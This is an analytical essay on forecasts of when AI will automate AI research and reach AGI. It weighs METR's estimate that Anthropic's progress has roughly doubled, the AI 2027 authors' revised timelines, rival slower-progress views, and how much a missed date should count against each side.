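Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

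Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The measure covers only well-specified tasks, on benchmarks where the models already score close to the maximum.

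Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, conceded that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks this reading no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

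Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for the 80% figure, the number that matters most for a feedback loop. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

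Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, drew the boldest conclusions from the report. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the old rate of progress, plausibly because of AI. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

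Cotra then worked backwards to how much AI must be helping each researcher:

1. AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers have sped up, their speed-up has to be the square of that, or four to nine times.
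3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about twelve in informal polls. If better AI keeps speeding up research at this rate, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli first accepted METR's findings and then changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that METR had ruled out training compute as the cause but not computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has every reason to give them more of it. In Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli borrowed, the speed of software progress is proportional to

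labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45,

and doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A week later, in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he concluded that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

He also thought the reported uplifts were absurd. By the same formula, a company whose AI made researchers seven times faster should be willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute to keep the AI. OpenAI had asked its researchers almost exactly this question, and the median answer was 30%. That implies a speed-up of (1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45 ÷ 0.55), or about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster.

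The second objection is strong against the polls, but it doesn't settle what is happening at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers were comparing the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3. He infers Anthropic's use of experiment compute from its incentives, because nobody outside the company has seen how much it used. If he is right, this matters a great deal for forecasting, because a company can't keep doubling its experiment compute without getting more chips.

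### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, their definition of AGI, would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

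They inferred that overall progress was about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is roughly 0.7. That estimate put reality five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February uplift had been the measure on which reality was furthest behind. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within months, or one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. If METR is right, the model's forecast was too slow, although critics had called it too aggressive. Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

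To get new dates, the authors kept only the simulation runs that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The dates moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler methods also gave later dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research automated by AI gave late 2027, and extending the staff's reported uplift gave mid-2028.

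These results agree fairly well, but most of them rely on evidence from Anthropic, so an error in its numbers would affect several of them. The filtering is also open to doubt. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, and if it is, the few runs that match are a poor basis for predicting what comes next. The authors looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

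Tadepalli's other objection concerns the last step, from the superhuman AI researcher to AGI. The authors' model treats this step as more AI research, which automated researchers would finish quickly. People with longer timelines often think the step needs data from other fields, which takes time to collect however good the researchers are. METR studied only the speed of AI development at one company, so its report supports a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 much better than it supports a 35–65% chance of AGI by the end of that year.

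## Slower-progress views, and what would count against each side

A missed date counts against *AI 2027* only to the extent that rival forecasters expected the miss but Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't. The main rivals agree that AI will keep improving, but they mostly disagree with *AI 2027* about what happens once AI can do much of an AI company's work.

### AI as normal technology

In the same month as AI 2027, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor published the best-known alternative, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy, rather than to a separate species. They expect industries to hand tasks over to AI slowly, as it proves reliable and companies rebuild their work around it. They also think nobody can build AGI in a laboratory alone, because AI would have to learn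 from real-world use, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, argues that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that such calculations about its limits will then stop mattering. Counted from 2025, that range runs to 2035, so most of it would remain even if AI had not started improving itself by the end of 2027.

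Later in 2025 the two camps wrote an essay together, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They all thought AI might beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which does virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely".

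In late 2025 both camps expected 2027 to pass without AGI, so a miss would have done little to show which was right, but the November 2026 forecast changed that.

One of their shared predictions, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis. A human shared the credit, and a computer can check a proof in a way it can't check most science. Still, both camps seem to have underestimated AI here, so the result doesn't favour either.

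Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would prove them wrong. They concede in the Asterisk essay that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful". Narayanan repeated the exception in a conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defending the framework unless something like self-improving AI causes a sudden break. But he and Kapoor also define AGI as a property of an AI and its surroundings together, so even if a model beat every expert on every test, they could say it wasn't AGI until it worked in hospitals and law firms. This makes their view harder to refute than it first appears.

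In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI had automated, and Narayanan predicted that even automating 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden jump. He expected people to still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over. He cited programming as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He also worried that researchers who consult the same models will have increasingly similar ideas.

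The precedent comes mostly from ordinary software companies. METR's report on Anthropic, two months later, suggests that AI companies may be different if the speed-up comes mainly from AI rather than extra computing power.

Disappointing progress also supports the normal-technology view less than people assume, because that view is mainly about how slowly capable AI spreads, and a weak model provides little evidence about that. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was a let-down might not have understood it.

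### Compute, data and the wider economy

Ege Erdil expects far more change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he expects it later than Kokotajlo does. He and Tamay Besiroglu used to run Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In April 2025 they told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was three decades away. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they stressed that AI would need more hardware and complementary innovations across the economy. Epoch never had an agreed position on this, and Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett argued for different timelines on its podcast.

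Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed the question with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They mainly disagreed about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil put the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years. Patel summarised their views by saying that Erdil sees about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo over 50%, that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

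Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. He also made checkable predictions for 2027: AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Forecasters with long timelines have therefore also been revising their dates, making them earlier. Patel, who had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

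A common reason for expecting delay is that, to learn every job, AI might need millions of recorded examples of people doing each one, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined this and other bottlenecks and concluded that they would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. That is a good argument against the view that an explosion is impossible, but it lends considerable support to doubts that one will be over by December 2027.

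### The same benchmarks, different timelines

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecasts were mostly close:

| | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
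| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

People who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, though those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

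A forecaster can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if she thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real work. Epoch cites Lifland and Erdil as two people who disagree about this, and another year of high scores won't settle their disagreement.

The survey can't show how real sceptics would have done, since few took part. Half the respondents expected such machines by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. But the survey does suggest measuring usefulness instead of test scores. Patel remarked that models were getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted. The revenue figure was almost double the forecast, which is evidence against Patel's claim about usefulness.

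### What one missed date is worth

One missed prediction can't refute a forecaster who gave the event a 50% chance, but it can lower her credibility relative to a rival who thought the event unlikely. The likelihood ratio measures the size of this shift. It is the probability the rival gave to the event not happening, divided by the probability she gave to the same outcome.

In an illustrative example, a rival forecaster gives TED-AI, the authors' version of AGI, a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

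| Chance the forecaster gave | Rival's advantage if TED-AI doesn't arrive | Forecaster's advantage if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 | 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10 |
| 20% | 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.2 | 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 |

Suppose a reader found the two views equally credible before a miss. If the short-timeline view had given the milestone a 50% chance, the middle of the 35–65% range in the November 2026 forecast, the reader should now put 66% on the rival view. If it had given the milestone a 20% chance, as Alexander implied about the AI 2027 scenario in 2025, the reader should put 54% on the rival. A miss would therefore be stronger evidence against the recent forecast than against the original scenario.

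Even if the rival had called TED-AI in 2027 impossible, his advantage over the 50% forecaster would be only a factor of 1 ÷ 0.50 = 2.

Misses become stronger evidence as the years pass. Suppose the first forecaster gave TED-AI a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and the rival gave it 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6, in the rival's favor. Against Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast, which gave AGI roughly even odds by some point in 2028, the same rival's ratio would be about 1.8.

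The figures from Patel's podcast lead to a similar conclusion. If no intelligence explosion happens before 2029, Erdil's 20% forecast will have given "no explosion" an 80% chance, 1.6 times the chance given by a 50% forecast. That would be some evidence for Erdil's view, but not enough to justify abandoning a worldview.

A more surprising observation would be much stronger evidence. Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report. If a rival model had given it 20%, that one observation would have favored the rival by a likelihood ratio of more than five. So it makes sense to look for events that one side thinks very unlikely, instead of waiting for a date that both sides think could pass uneventfully.

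### Observations that would separate the views

The philosopher Dan Williams supports this approach. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each part of the fast view combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how quickly it gets there. A late arrival counts mainly against the speed. These observations would test the four claims in *AI 2027* separately:

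| Claim | What would count against *AI 2027* | What would count against its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Date | No automated coder by the end of 2028 | TED-AI before 2029 |
| Capability trend | AI tops the benchmarks, but its success on long, messy tasks inside companies levels off | AI completes open-ended research projects as well as the researchers who would otherwise do them |
| Feedback loop | A company automates coding, and its overall progress doesn't speed up | Progress keeps accelerating at a company whose computing power for experiments grows no faster than before |
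| Short takeoff | Automated researchers work for two years without producing TED-AI | TED-AI follows automated researchers within months, even in fields with little training data |

Some evidence on the capability trend is already available. Naam calculated that the time horizons in the original scenario were 111 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI, and 114 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. If that continues through 2027, the scenario will have forecast benchmark results correctly but misjudged what they measure.

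For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Narayanan and Kapoor's group gave AI agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The group announced the findings under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Narayanan cited limits in creativity and judgement but said AI might overcome them soon. Two papers are a small sample, but the method is good because models can't have been trained on unpublished answers.

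The same researchers run CRUX, a project that tests AI on real-world tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* describes its first trial, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The two camps had promised to develop shared metrics, but Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists 17 authors for the CRUX paper, none of them from *AI 2027*. A result would persuade more people if both sides had agreed beforehand on what it meant.

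The feedback loop is the best thing to test during 2027 because the test doesn't have to wait for AGI, but it does need a threshold. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that software research would speed up fivefold. If a company automated all its coding and its software research was only 1.5 times as fast a year later, that would be strong evidence against their takeoff forecast. If it were four times as fast, that would be evidence against Narayanan's prediction instead.

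### What can spoil a test

The assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown is reasonable, since a forecast of what is technically possible shouldn't count as wrong because a government bans the technology. But it also gives the forecasters an excuse for a miss. Suppose they give TED-AI a 50% chance without a slowdown and no chance with one, and think a slowdown is 40% likely. Then their overall chance that it arrives is 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%, so a miss is weaker evidence against them.

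The forecasters may soon be able to cite a slowdown as the reason for missed milestones. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and that OpenAI has echoed the call to pace AI development. The forecasters could protect their forecast's credibility by saying now how long a delay would count as substantial. Even after a slowdown, anyone could compare the uplift before it with what the forecast predicted for that date.

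Secrecy could also make it hard to tell whether a milestone was missed. If a company builds an automated researcher and doesn't release it, its employees will know months before anyone else. Outsiders might say in January 2028 that the milestone was missed and have to retract that in June.

Other predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade the last prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which says only "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and scored last year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong, so he will have to decide what he meant by AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel defined its terms first. It asked when AI would outperform top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost, and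 the median answer was 2050.

A precise milestone can also measure the wrong thing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code. Greenblatt objected that the share of lines AI writes has no clear relationship to how much AI speeds up the work.

### Tests people have already proposed

Greenblatt wrote the most careful test so far for a different forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* lists three things such AI should be able to do:

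1. automate AI research and development fully, or very nearly;
2. do the same for the remote scientific work of any one company, in most fields;
3. automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would call Anthropic's prediction clearly false if AI is obviously capable of none of these by the start of July 2027. He gave the prediction a 6% chance. Anthropic never stated a probability, so he assumed about 50%. He warned that one miss at those odds shouldn't change anyone's mind too much.

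He also set interim milestones by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length. By September 2026, research engineers would be working five times as fast, and AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take people many months. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April, ahead of his schedule. But in October, OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of research tasks that take two to four hours, far behind his schedule. The companies and the kinds of work differ, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on self-reported uplift alone. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote of fully self-improving AI that "we are not there yet".

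Marcus prefers to challenge forecasts with bets. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Elon Musk's forecast of AGI. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus later challenged Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025.

In December 2024 he agreed terms with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks:

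- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert;
- write Pulitzer-calibre books;
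- write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needed to be more than about 91% confident for the bet to be worth taking on the money alone.

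The bet is still running, and the judges may take months to decide. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. AI has since improved a lot at several of the tasks. Anthropic used Claude to cut a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and Erdil's prediction about Steam games goes beyond what Marcus asked for.

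But Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win the bet, so AI must manage at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks even if it does everything else. Judges will disagree about what counts as Oscar-calibre. An AI could also automate AI research while writing mediocre screenplays and books, so Marcus could win the bet even if the central claim of *AI 2027* came true.

The loosest test came from a blogger who proposed in 2025 that people worried about AI doom should reconsider if the situation in 2028 "feels basically like it does today". The blogger compared their warnings to an audio illusion in which a tone seems to rise forever without getting any higher.

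In reply to the wager, several people said 2028 was too early. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power will probably slow around 2030, and if the fastest growth in history hasn't produced AGI by then, its arrival becomes less likely with each later year. A third disliked the terms because, if the pessimists are right, nobody may be alive to concede the bet.

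The replies were right about most forecasters in 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since put a large share of their probability on 2027, so the start of 2028 is a reasonable time to ask them what they got wrong. It will still be early to ask that of someone whose median is 2035.
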